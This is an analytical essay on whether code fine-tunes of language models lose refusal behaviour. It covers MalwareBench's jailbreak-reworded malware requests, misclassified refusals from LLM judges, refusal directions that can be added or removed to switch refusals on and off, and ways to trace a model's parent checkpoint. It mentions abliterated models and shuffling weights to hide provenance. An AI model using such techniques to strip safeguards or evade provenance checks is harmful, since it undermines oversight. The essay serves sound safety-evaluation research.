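Larger projects now tune finished models to work as coding agents. SWE-agent-LM-32B, released in 2025 by an academic project on automated software engineering, is usually described as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on records of agents solving programming tasks. DeepSWE, released the same year by Agentica and Together AI, is usually described as Qwen3-32B with further reinforcement learning on software tasks. Both parent models had already been through post-training, unlike the base model used for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

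SWE-agent-LM was fine-tuned from a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and the source of that family's refusals is undocumented. If the refusals were accidental, losing them would change the model's behaviour but would not strictly be a loss of safety training.

DeepSWE's reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing tests, could directly discourage refusals only if the model sometimes refused during training. Ordinary bug fixes would seldom prompt a refusal. The training could still weaken refusals as a side effect of other changes to the weights, much as training on harmless instructions does.

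Neither project appears to have published a comparison of its agent's refusals with its parent's. Their developers mainly advertise how many software problems the agents solve. The comparison would be fairly easy to run because both parents and both agents are public. A tester could give each agent and its parent the same malware requests under the same system prompt, first as chat messages and then as tasks in a code repository. Testing both forms matters because an agent might still refuse to write ransomware in chat but complete the same program when it appears as an unfinished file.

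Testing the effect of code itself on small models would take even less compute. Someone could tune Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the same 10,000 exercises, with the same settings, and measure refusals before and after. If only the Instruct model refused less after tuning, ordinary coding data would have caused the drop. If neither did, the 13-point loss in LeetCoder would need another explanation, such as the model's size, its particular training data or the way the judges read its answers.

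## Why models never trained to refuse still record refusals

StarCoder has no known safety training, yet MalwareBench reports a refusal rate of 46.83% for it. CodeGen-350M, a tiny code model released before ChatGPT, scores 54.57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to refuse, scores 61.25% on the same prompts. Most of the refusals recorded for StarCoder and CodeGen are probably incoherent answers that the judges misclassified. But some base models do refuse harmful requests, apparently because they learned to from their pretraining text. In either case, a model fine-tuned from such a base model can seem to have lost safety training that the base model never had.

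### What MalwareBench counts as a refusal

MalwareBench's 320 requests cover six broad kinds of malicious software, such as information theft and denial of service, and 29 narrower functions. "Rough" requests give only a general aim, such as writing a trojan, while "detailed" ones specify features or vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues reworded every request with each of the eleven jailbreak methods, which gave another 3,520 prompts, and tested 29 models on them. The rates above come from these reworded prompts.

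The three judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On MalwareBench's scale, a score of 0 counts as a refusal, and an incoherent or irrelevant answer should score 1. In one published example, CodeGen-350M was asked for a script to redirect a server's traffic to malicious websites. It responded with a Python function that reads a dictionary from a file, which correctly scored 1.

The judges did not always apply this rule correctly. Three human experts labelled 300 answers, and Li and colleagues compared each judge with them:

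| Judge | Agreed with the experts on refusal | Answers wrongly marked as refusals | Refusals wrongly marked as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.67% | 7.33% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.00% | 24.67% | 1.33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.00% | 3.00% | 10.00% |

The paper doesn't define its two kinds of error, false negatives and false positives. GPT-4o-mini has by far the most false negatives and also reports by far the most refusals, so a false negative is almost certainly an answer wrongly marked as a refusal.

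GPT-4o-mini's errors are large enough to explain why it labels so many answers as refusals. The average refusal rate of the 29 models is 63.20% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 45.05% with GPT-4o. Subtracting each judge's net error brings both averages to about 40%. This correction is rough because the 300 answers may not be typical of the rest.

### Judges disagree most about base models

StarCoder's refusal rate is 31.93% with GPT-4o as the judge, 74.15% with GPT-4o-mini and 34.40% with Llama 3.3. The published 46.83% is the average of these three rates, none of which is close to it. For OpenAI's o1, which does refuse, the rates from all three judges fall between 76% and 80%.

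The judges disagree most about CodeGen-350M, StarCoder and the 3B and 15B versions of StarCoder2, where the highest and lowest rates are 42 to 47 points apart. All four appear to be base models. A page of unrelated code is harder to classify than a clear refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) gives its judge only the labels "refusal" and "non-refusal", so, like most of Han and Takahashi's scoring rules, it has no category for incoherent answers.

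Li and colleagues write that small models tend to respond to malicious requests but often misread them and produce irrelevant output, which usually scores 1. This explains the models' low quality scores, but it explains their refusal rates only if the judges also marked some of that output as refusals, which Li and colleagues don't report.

StarCoder's scores suggest that GPT-4o-mini recorded many incoherent or irrelevant outputs as refusals. A refusal scores 0, an incoherent or irrelevant answer scores 1, and better answers score more. GPT-4o gave StarCoder an average score of 0.95, or 95 points per 100 outputs, and counted 68 of those 100 as answers. If each answer received the minimum of 1 point, 27 points would remain, enough to raise at most 27 answers above 1. GPT-4o therefore scored at least 41 outputs in every 100 as incoherent or irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini marked 42 more outputs in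 every 100 as refusals than GPT-4o did, and many of these were probably the same incoherent or irrelevant outputs.

StarCoder also reacts to the rewording in the opposite way to a model that refuses harmful requests, and seems to "refuse" most when the text is hard to read. When one method split a request into separate letters and hid them in harmless sentences, Mistral Large, a general chat model, refused 1.46% of the prompts, its lowest rate for any method, while StarCoder's recorded rate was 64.17%, its highest. When another method left the harmful aim visible and added examples to the prompt, Mistral Large refused 84.27%, its highest rate, and StarCoder's recorded rate was 29.79%, its lowest.

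The direct requests provide similar evidence about CodeGen. Li and colleagues publish direct-request results for twelve models, and eleven of them refused detailed requests more often than rough ones, by 10 to 37 percentage points. CodeGen's recorded refusal rate was 66.67% for rough requests and 65.20% for detailed ones. If CodeGen were recognising malicious requests, the extra detail should have made some difference.

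StarCoder's recorded refusals may not all be mistakes. Its recorded refusal rate is 59% for programs that download and spread other malware and 42% for information theft, and most of the other models also refuse requests for malware-spreading programs more often. StarCoder may have a weak tendency to refuse blatant requests. The judges may also be more likely to record a refusal when the request looks worse.

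### Did WizardCoder lose StarCoder's refusals?

WizardCoder-15B is a fine-tune of StarCoder, and its refusal rate on the reworded prompts is 20.51%. The usual formula gives

E = 46.83 − 20.51 = 26.32 percentage points

StarCoder had no safety training to lose, so the drop in recorded refusals from StarCoder to WizardCoder can't be erosion, even though it looks like it because the comparison uses the right parent and the same prompts and judges. Instruction tuning may have taught WizardCoder to write coherent answers, which the judges would be less likely to mistake for refusals.

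The quality scores make it possible to test this. Let S be a model's average score over all its outputs and R its refusal rate. Since refusals score 0, the average quality of the answers it does give is

Q = S / (1 − R)

For StarCoder this is 0.87 / 0.5317, or about 1.6, between an irrelevant answer and a basic idea without code. For WizardCoder it is 2.19 / 0.7949, or about 2.8, close to a detailed description with brief, flawed code. Each of the three judges rates WizardCoder's answers higher, by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

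WizardCoder must also have improved on the kind of prompt StarCoder was already answering, because fewer refusals alone can't explain this improvement. StarCoder's answers earn 87 points per 100 prompts and WizardCoder's earn 219, a difference of 132. WizardCoder refuses 26 fewer prompts per 100. If it only matched StarCoder on the prompts StarCoder answered, those 26 extra answers would have to earn about 5 points each, but the maximum is 4.

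The figures are consistent with the model losing no refusals at all. Suppose it really refuses 2 prompts in 100 both before and after fine-tuning, which is about the rate at which StarCoder 2 declined or gave a warning when Deatc labelled its answers by hand. Suppose also that fine-tuning cut the number of incoherent outputs from 80 to 36, and that GPT-4o mistakes three in eight of these for refusals and GPT-4o-mini nine in ten.

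| Outputs per 100 prompts | StarCoder | WizardCoder-15B |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Incoherent outputs (assumed) | 80 | 36 |
| Relevant answers (assumed) | 18 | 62 |
| Refusals GPT-4o would report | 32 | 15.5 |
| Refusals GPT-4o did report | 31.9 | 14.6 |
| Refusals GPT-4o-mini would report | 74 | 34.4 |
| Refusals GPT-4o-mini did report | 74.2 | 37.8 |

These assumptions were chosen to fit the published rates, so the close match doesn't confirm them. But the match does show that a 26-point difference can arise without any change in how often a model refuses. Reading a hundred of each model's answers would show how much of the difference is real.

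### Do code models refuse more than general models?

Li and colleagues report that code models refused 70.56% of direct requests on average, while general models refused 51.19%. If code training weakened safety training, one would expect code models to refuse less often than general models. But each average covers only five models, and the difference depends heavily on which models are included.

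The five code models are Qwen-Coder-Turbo (73.44%), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (69.69%), CodeGen-350M (65.63%) and two sizes of Code Llama - Instruct. CodeGen doesn't belong in the comparison, because it is a base model and its refusals are probably incoherent answers. Its rate is close to the average, so leaving it out raises the code models' average only slightly, to 71.8%. Leaving out Code Llama - Instruct 70B, which has by far the highest rate, lowers the average to 65.8%.

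The average for general models omits two reasoning models that Li and colleagues also tested, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Including them raises it to 54.4%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the low refusal rates of Llama 3.3 70B (25.31%) and Mistral Large (32.19%). The other five general models average 64.6%, very close to the average for code models without Code Llama 70B. Detecting a general tendency for code models to refuse more or less would require a larger sample.

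Comparing related models is more informative. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and DeepSeek's general V2 chat model share most of their early pretraining. The code model refused 53.64% of the reworded prompts and the chat model refused 43.35%, and all three judges recorded a higher refusal rate for the code model. Their answers were almost equal in quality, so incoherence doesn't explain the difference.

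Much of this difference comes from a single rewording method, for which the code model's refusal rate is exactly 100%. That figure might reflect a technical failure or a filter outside the model. Without that method, the rates are 49.0% and 44.5%. Even so, these results give no sign that specialising in code made DeepSeek's model less likely to refuse than its general relative.

### Why rates from different benchmarks can't be compared

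MalwareBench reports a refusal rate of 47.27% for StarCoder 2 15B, although the same model, or a closely related one, gave harmless answers to only 1.5% of Deatc's prompts. Unlike Deatc, MalwareBench used disguised requests, a temperature of 0.9 instead of zero, and language models as judges. The two percentages alone don't show which of these differences mattered most.

Young and Moody base their warning about such comparisons on a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts. They point out that a model that refuses 80% of the prompts in each of two collections may not have behaved the same way in both.

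The form of a request can strongly affect whether a model refuses it. RMCBench contains both requests in ordinary language and requests that supply code for the model to complete or change. The eleven models in its original study refused 40.36% of the first kind and 11.52% of the second, so the overall rate of 28.71% depends on the benchmark's mix of the two. JAWS-Bench found that running a model as a coding agent made attacks succeed about 1.6 times as often as prompting it directly.

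The collections also vary in how openly their requests state a harmful aim. Scam2Prompt uses ordinary-looking requests that mention no harmful aim, and tests whether the resulting code contains links to scam websites. A model with thorough safety training could fail this test without receiving a request it was trained to refuse.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a coding request. Wahed and colleagues took 36 coding prompts from AdvBench, while Young and Moody count 129 of its 520 prompts as requests for executable code.

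Labelling is another difference. According to Young and Moody, none of the thirteen collections reports a standard measure of how well independent raters agree on which answers are refusals. They also write that no collection provides human labels for checking an automated judge, but this contradicts their description of MalwareBench, which has the 300 expert labels.

Even refusal rates from a single benchmark need careful reading. The MalwareBench paper's abstract reports an average refusal rate of 39.92% on reworded prompts, but its full results average 49.65%. Young and Moody repeat the lower figure.

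Some benchmarks can separate refusals from failed attempts. RedCode, one of the thirteen, runs the model's code in an isolated environment, so a program that doesn't work need not count as a refusal. A simpler check is to include harmless requests of the same kind and length. If StarCoder's recorded refusal rate were also 47% for harmless coding tasks, its rate for malware would not be evidence of safety.

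### Base models that do refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues included such a control in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) and still found refusals. They tested three general base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat versions.

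The 48% is unlikely to come from incoherent answers. Kissane and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they also read answers as a check. Unrelated code would not be counted. However, the method may also count answers where the model says it doesn't know how to do something, because these may begin with the same phrases.

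They then tested whether the base models refuse in the same way as the chat models. They took a model's average internal activations on 32 harmful instructions and subtracted its average on 32 harmless ones, which gave a refusal direction. Let r be that direction, scaled to length 1, and x the model's activations as it reads and writes. Two changes are possible:

- Adding the direction, x + αr, should make the model refuse more. The number α sets the strength.
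- Removing it, x − (x · r)r, should make the model refuse less.

Adding the direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests to more than 88%, and could also make them refuse harmless ones. Directions from either the base or the chat version had this effect. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training in these two models mostly strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

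One explanation is that the pretraining data contained ChatGPT's answers. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sound like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT's answers can't be the only source of refusals.

LLaMA 1 refused differently, however. Its refusals were short and blunt, and many of those produced by adding its own direction were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, removing the direction stopped refusals only when the researchers derived it from Vicuna itself. Chat training seems to have given Vicuna a new way of refusing. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than the other two, which may explain some of the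 difference.

The prompt has a large effect on how often a base model refuses. The researchers formatted each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a base model continues with whatever an assistant would be likely to say. A comment below the post reports a test on Pythia 12B, an older base model with well-documented training data. The model refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain "User" and "Assistant" format. It refused 100% when the prompt first described a helpful, polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

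### What later studies of Olmo found

Studies of the Allen Institute's Olmo models suggest that refusals in a base model can also be weak. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the base 1B OLMo 2 model, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of the 60 harmful test prompts.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal directions of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B. The cosine between them was 0.155. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and comparable unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model's direction only faintly resembles the instruction-tuned model's. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, so more pretraining at that stage was not bringing the two directions closer.

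Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds most of Olmo 3's refusal mechanism. Kissane and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen and Gemma. Both could be right, since the developers used different pretraining data and the studies measured different things. A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that a base model never refuses, because the model could refuse through another mechanism, as LLaMA 1 seems to.

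### How refusals get into pretraining text

People refuse things in ordinary text, and an assistant in a story or a forum exchange may well decline to help with a crime. One of the post's authors suggested a more mundane source, noting that apologies followed by "I don't know how to" are very common online. That would fit the incompetent refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia.

Developers' choices about pretraining data probably add more refusals. Commenters on the post point out that Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and they suspect the same of Qwen 1.5. They also note that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If filtering removes examples of people complying with harmful requests but leaves examples of people declining them, refusal becomes the more likely continuation.

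Some researchers deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses and explains why. The topics include malware and hacking. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding safety reflections to pretraining cut the share of successful attacks on a base model, before any fine-tuning, from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in another version.

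A model pretrained on data like this has had safety training, even if its developers call it a base model. If a code fine-tune of it refused less, "erosion" could therefore be the right word. A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean a high refusal rate, however. Only 9.89% of attacks succeeded against the untreated model, which had no added safety text, but it may not have refused the rest.

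### Can coding data carry refusals too?

A code model could learn ChatGPT's refusals from its pretraining data as well as from the answers in fine-tuning data like WizardCoder's. Programmers paste chatbot conversations into notebooks and bug reports, and some public repositories contain files of chatbot-written training examples. A code model that trains on this material will learn to predict the refusals in it.

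General chat models show that fine-tuning data can teach a model to refuse. Vicuna is usually described as LLaMA 1 fine-tuned on conversations users shared from ChatGPT, with no separate safety training. Kissane and colleagues found that, unlike LLaMA 1, it refuses with long, moralising explanations. The three chat models they tested, including Vicuna, refused 90% of requests on average, so Vicuna must have refused at least about 70%, compared with about half for LLaMA 1.

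Coding data probably contains fewer refusals than general conversations, since exercises like WizardCoder-15B's seldom prompt any and filters like Qwen2.5-Coder's discard many. But WizardCoder-33B may still have learned to refuse from such data. GPT-4o marked 49.55% of its MalwareBench answers as refusals, and GPT-4o-mini marked 53.10%. Its other answers average about 3.2 out of 4, so incoherence explains its recorded refusals less convincingly than StarCoder's. If its parent was a DeepSeek-Coder base model, the fine-tuning data would be the most likely source of any real refusals. However, Llama 3.3 marked only 13.66% of the answers as refusals, and nobody appears to have published a manual review of them.

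Pretraining could also explain some of Qwen2.5-Coder's undocumented refusals. The Qwen 1.5 base model refused some requests, so Qwen2.5 plausibly had some tendency to refuse as well. The coding models started from Qwen2.5's weights and would have inherited that tendency even though their parent was not an aligned model.

Code Llama 7B started from the Llama 2 7B base model. According to Kissane and colleagues, an earlier paper by Qi and colleagues showed that this base model refuses some harmful requests. Training on code could therefore have removed a few refusals that nobody had deliberately taught. If so, Code Llama would refuse fewer harmful requests than its base model without having lost any safety training.

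None of this shows that a code base model has learned to refuse from its training text. Kissane and colleagues, Labunets, and Reblitz-Richardson all studied general models. The 48% comes from JailbreakBench, and Young and Moody count only about ten of its 100 requests as relevant to malicious code. The closest evidence from a code model is Deatc's result for StarCoder 2, in which real refusals were rare.

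The missing experiment would take few resources. A researcher could give Llama 2 7B and plain Code Llama 7B the same malware requests and matching harmless tasks, in the same conversation format, then label the answers as refusals, attempts or nonsense. The same comparison would work for the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

A further experiment could test the effect of a teacher's refusals by adapting the design of *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) to code. The paper mixes refusals from a safety dataset into the answers of three ordinary instruction sets, then measures how often the tuned models refuse both unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Repeating this with programming exercises and varying the number of refusals would show how many a code model needs in its training data before it starts refusing malware requests.

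## How to establish which checkpoint a code model came from

A fall in refusals counts as erosion only if the parent model had safety training, but many code models have an undocumented or ambiguously named parent. Documents, weights, internal activations and behaviour can all help to identify the parent. Reading documents takes minutes, and comparing weights takes little more than a large download. Checking activations and behaviour involves running the models, so those checks come later.

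### Documents and parent tags

The best source is a technical report in which the developer names the exact starting checkpoint, as Meta did for Code Llama. If the developer names only a model family, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-Coder, the parent could be a base model or a chat model. Most public fine-tunes have no report, only a model card (a description written by the uploader) and a tag for the parent model.

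Many model cards contain little information. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters from four model families with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. A keyword filter for terms about fine-tuning and safety kept 1,298 of them. A language model then classified 1,067 cards as documenting the task, 1,060 the training method, 362 the dataset, 147 safety, and only 65 all four.

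Even the count of 147 is a poor guide to how many models had safety training, because a card could qualify by describing the removal of refusals. Among the models they later tested, Han and Takahashi list safety notes for one whose maker had removed its refusals and for the Llama-3.2-1B base model, which they describe as having Meta's default safety. None of their four questions was about which checkpoint a model started from.

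Naming conventions also differ between model families. Meta uses the plain name Llama-3.2-1B for the base model and adds "Instruct" for the chat version, while Alibaba uses the plain name Qwen3-1.7B for the post-trained model and adds "Base" for the base model. Han and Takahashi's search counted derivatives of both versions together within each family. It found 562 fine-tunes and adapters for the Qwen3-1.7B family, but Hugging Face listed only 244 under Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so more than half probably came from the post-trained version.

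Parent tags are more specific, but they come from the uploader or the uploader's software, and Han and Takahashi report some mismatches. Tracing them to the original model can also take several steps. The tag on a coding model by vijay-ravichander leads to a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uploaded by Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, and that copy leads to Meta's release. Akel built a Python model from Unsloth's copy of the base version and describes the process as turning a base model into an instruct model. "Instruct" here means only that the model learned to follow instructions.

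A model card can identify the parent and still leave the source of any refusals unclear. Harryxun's card for *llama32-code-ds* lists the base Llama-3.2-1B as the parent but gives the training data as "an unknown dataset", which might or might not contain refusals. The model *llama3-1b-coding-fp16*, uploaded by mushfiqurrobin, has no card. Its 1.24 billion parameters fit Llama 3.2 1B, but the base and Instruct versions are the same size, so only comparing the weights could show which one it came from.

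### Measuring the distance to each possible parent

A lightly tuned model's weights stay close to those of the checkpoint it started from. A tester can measure the distance to each candidate by subtracting its weights from the code model's, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The candidate with the smaller distance is the more likely parent.

Here is an invented example in which each model has only two weights:

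| Model | Weights | Distance to base | Distance to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| Chat | (3, 5) | 1 | 0 |
| A: light tuning from base | (3.1, 4.1) | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| B: light tuning from chat | (3.1, 4.9) | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| C: long code training from chat | (7, 2) | 4.47 | 5.00 |

A and B are each about six times closer to their real parent than to the other candidate. C started from the chat model but ended up closer to the base model, because its code training moved it much further than chat training had moved its parent.

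A complete reversal like this is less likely in a real model, where unrelated weight changes are nearly perpendicular, but the gap between the two distances still shrinks. If code training moves a model ten times as far as chat training did, and at right angles to it, the model ends up 10 units from its true parent and √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, from the other candidate. A slight drift back towards the base could hide that difference, so the method suits hobbyists' fine-tunes better than heavily trained models like Code Llama.

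Han and Takahashi measured only the distance to the instruct model, using one matrix in a middle layer. Sushi-Coder, whose model card is ambiguous about its parent, differs from the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B by 1.9%. Without the distance to Qwen3-1.7B-Base for comparison, that figure doesn't show which of the two is the parent. Both candidates are public, so the missing distance would be easy to measure.

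Comparing every layer helps, because fine-tuning may leave some unchanged. The maker of one Qwen3.5-27B fine-tune trained only layers 48 to 63, and Han and Takahashi found no difference from the reference model at layer 28. If a code model has layers that match the chat version exactly and differ from the base, it was almost certainly fine-tuned from the chat version.

### Testing whether two models are related at all

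Sometimes even a model's family is in doubt. The raw distance between two models' weights is a poor test of whether they are related, since earlier research found that some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a more reliable test of whether two models started from separate random weights.

The test uses the hidden units inside each layer. Their order is arbitrary, so there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning normally keeps the parent's order. The version that uses weights works as follows:

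1. Take the weights leading into each hidden unit and compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order. If unit i pairs with unit π(i) and there are h units, the Spearman rank correlation is r = 1 − 6Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

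If four units each pair with the unit in the same position, r is 1. If they pair with units 2, 4, 1 and 3 respectively, the squared differences in position add up to 10 and r is 0.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The tester sets the false alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At 0.01, about one unrelated pair in 100 will look related. Sharing training data does not cause a false alarm. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights, the test did not link them.

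The test also works after long code training. It linked Code Llama 7B to Llama 2 7B, and Llemma to Llama 2. Llemma is a mathematics model built on Code Llama and trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. The test can also identify a parent that a developer has not documented. Zhu and colleagues used it to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B.

The test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, however, which seriously limits its use for questions about safety training. It should link Code Llama to Llama 2-Chat even though neither came from the other. It could confirm that Qwen2.5-Coder is linked to Qwen2.5 without showing whether training started from the base or the instruction-tuned version. It also treats a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as independent, so it misses inheritance through data.

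Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which changes the weights but not the outputs. Zhu and colleagues offer a second version that resists shuffling and works across architectures. Its results are not exact p-values, although they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

A tester who lacks the weights can use the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which needs only API access. The tester sends the same prompts to the code model and its suspected parent, counts how often their outputs match, and compares that rate with the rates for unrelated control models. A match rate well above the controls suggests that the code model descends from the suspected parent, while one within their range is inconclusive.

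This approach assumes that fine-tuning changes a model only a little, which is doubtful for long code training. Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions and found that Code Llama 7B differed more from Llama 2 7B than two unrelated models did. A high match rate would also be ambiguous, because a sibling model or one trained on the suspected parent's answers might match often too.

### Comparing refusal directions

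A tester can also compare how two models represent harmful requests. Han and Takahashi calculated a refusal direction for each fine-tune and for its instruct model, using activations at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos(r₁, r₂) = (r₁ · r₂) / (|r₁| |r₂|)

The score is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows the results for the eight Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints, with each model's average loss across the audit's four areas. A negative loss means the checkpoint scored better than Instruct.

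| Checkpoint | Cosine with Instruct | Average loss, points |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 0.40 | 15.5 |
| code-instruct | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| CyberXP | 0.86 | −3.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| APIGen-FC | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | 0.98 | −3.0 |
| Abliterated | 1.00 | 1.3 |

The three lowest cosines belong to the base model and the two fine-tunes whose cards name it as their parent. The other five, which probably all came from Instruct, score at least 0.86. A cosine of 0.21 also supports the suspicion that the 8B fine-tune hh_harmful started from a base model, since the other three in its group score between 0.77 and 0.95. Sushi-Coder's 0.97 suggests it came from the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B.

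These are only clues. Two fine-tunes that seem to have started from post-trained Qwen models score 0.57 and 0.71, so a fairly low cosine doesn't rule out an aligned parent. No single cut-off works for every model either, since the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B have a cosine of 0.40, far higher than Reblitz-Richardson's figure for Olmo 3 7B. Han and Takahashi also report that changing the layer or how they averaged tokens could shift the cosine by about 0.5 for several models.

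The cosine is even less useful for estimating how much safety a model has lost. Across the 12 small fine-tunes, its rank correlation with the average loss was −0.23, where −1 would mean that a lower cosine always went with a larger loss. Across all 20 models, the correlation was no stronger than 0.3 in either direction. The Abliterated model has a cosine of 1.00 even though its maker set out to remove its refusals. A model can apparently keep the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests but no longer refuse the harmful ones.

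### Testing the base, chat and code models side by side

Once the candidates are known, the tester can give all three models the same malware requests and harmless programming tasks of similar length. Each model should first use its own prompt template, because a chat model may refuse less when the markers around a request are unfamiliar. A base model usually has no template, so a plain "User" and "Assistant" format is enough. A shared template like Han and Takahashi's can hide what each model does by default.

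A second run should use the same plain format for all three models, since calculating erosion requires matching conditions. If the code model refuses less than the chat model in one run but not the other, the difference is at least partly due to the template.

The judge should see both the request and the answer, and should decide whether the answer is coherent and relevant before marking it as a refusal or an attempt, because judges can mistake incoherent output for refusals. Automatic checks for garbled text help, but they miss a good deal. They would pass a well-written story or a working program that was irrelevant to the request. Han and Takahashi's scan, which looked for signs such as missing spaces, flagged between 0.3% and 3.8% of the unpatched answers in each group of models.

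Suppose a code model responds to 100 malware requests with 5 refusals, 15 attempts and 80 irrelevant answers. Its refusal rate is 5%, but refusals make up 25% of its relevant responses. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate both percentages.

You can't tell which checkpoint a code model came from by its behaviour. A code model that refuses as rarely as the base model may have started from the base, or it may have started from the chat model and lost all of its safety behaviour. A high refusal rate is just as ambiguous.

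### A decision procedure

1. Look for the exact starting checkpoint in the developer's report or the model card, and follow any parent tags back to the original release. A clear statement from the developer is usually enough unless other evidence contradicts it.
2. If the documents are vague or missing, compare the weights with both the base and the chat version, layer by layer. Accept a parent if some layers match it exactly or if it is clearly the closer of the two.
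3. If the distances are nearly equal, use an independence test to confirm the family and the refusal-direction cosine as a further clue. Record the parent as unknown if the evidence is still mixed. If the weights are not public, an output test may identify the family at best.
4. Check whether the parent had safety training. If it did not, look for the source of any refusals in the data added later.
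5. If the parent did have safety training, run the three-model comparison and calculate the fall in refusals from parent to child. If the parent is unknown, report the differences from both the base and the chat model, and do not call either one erosion.
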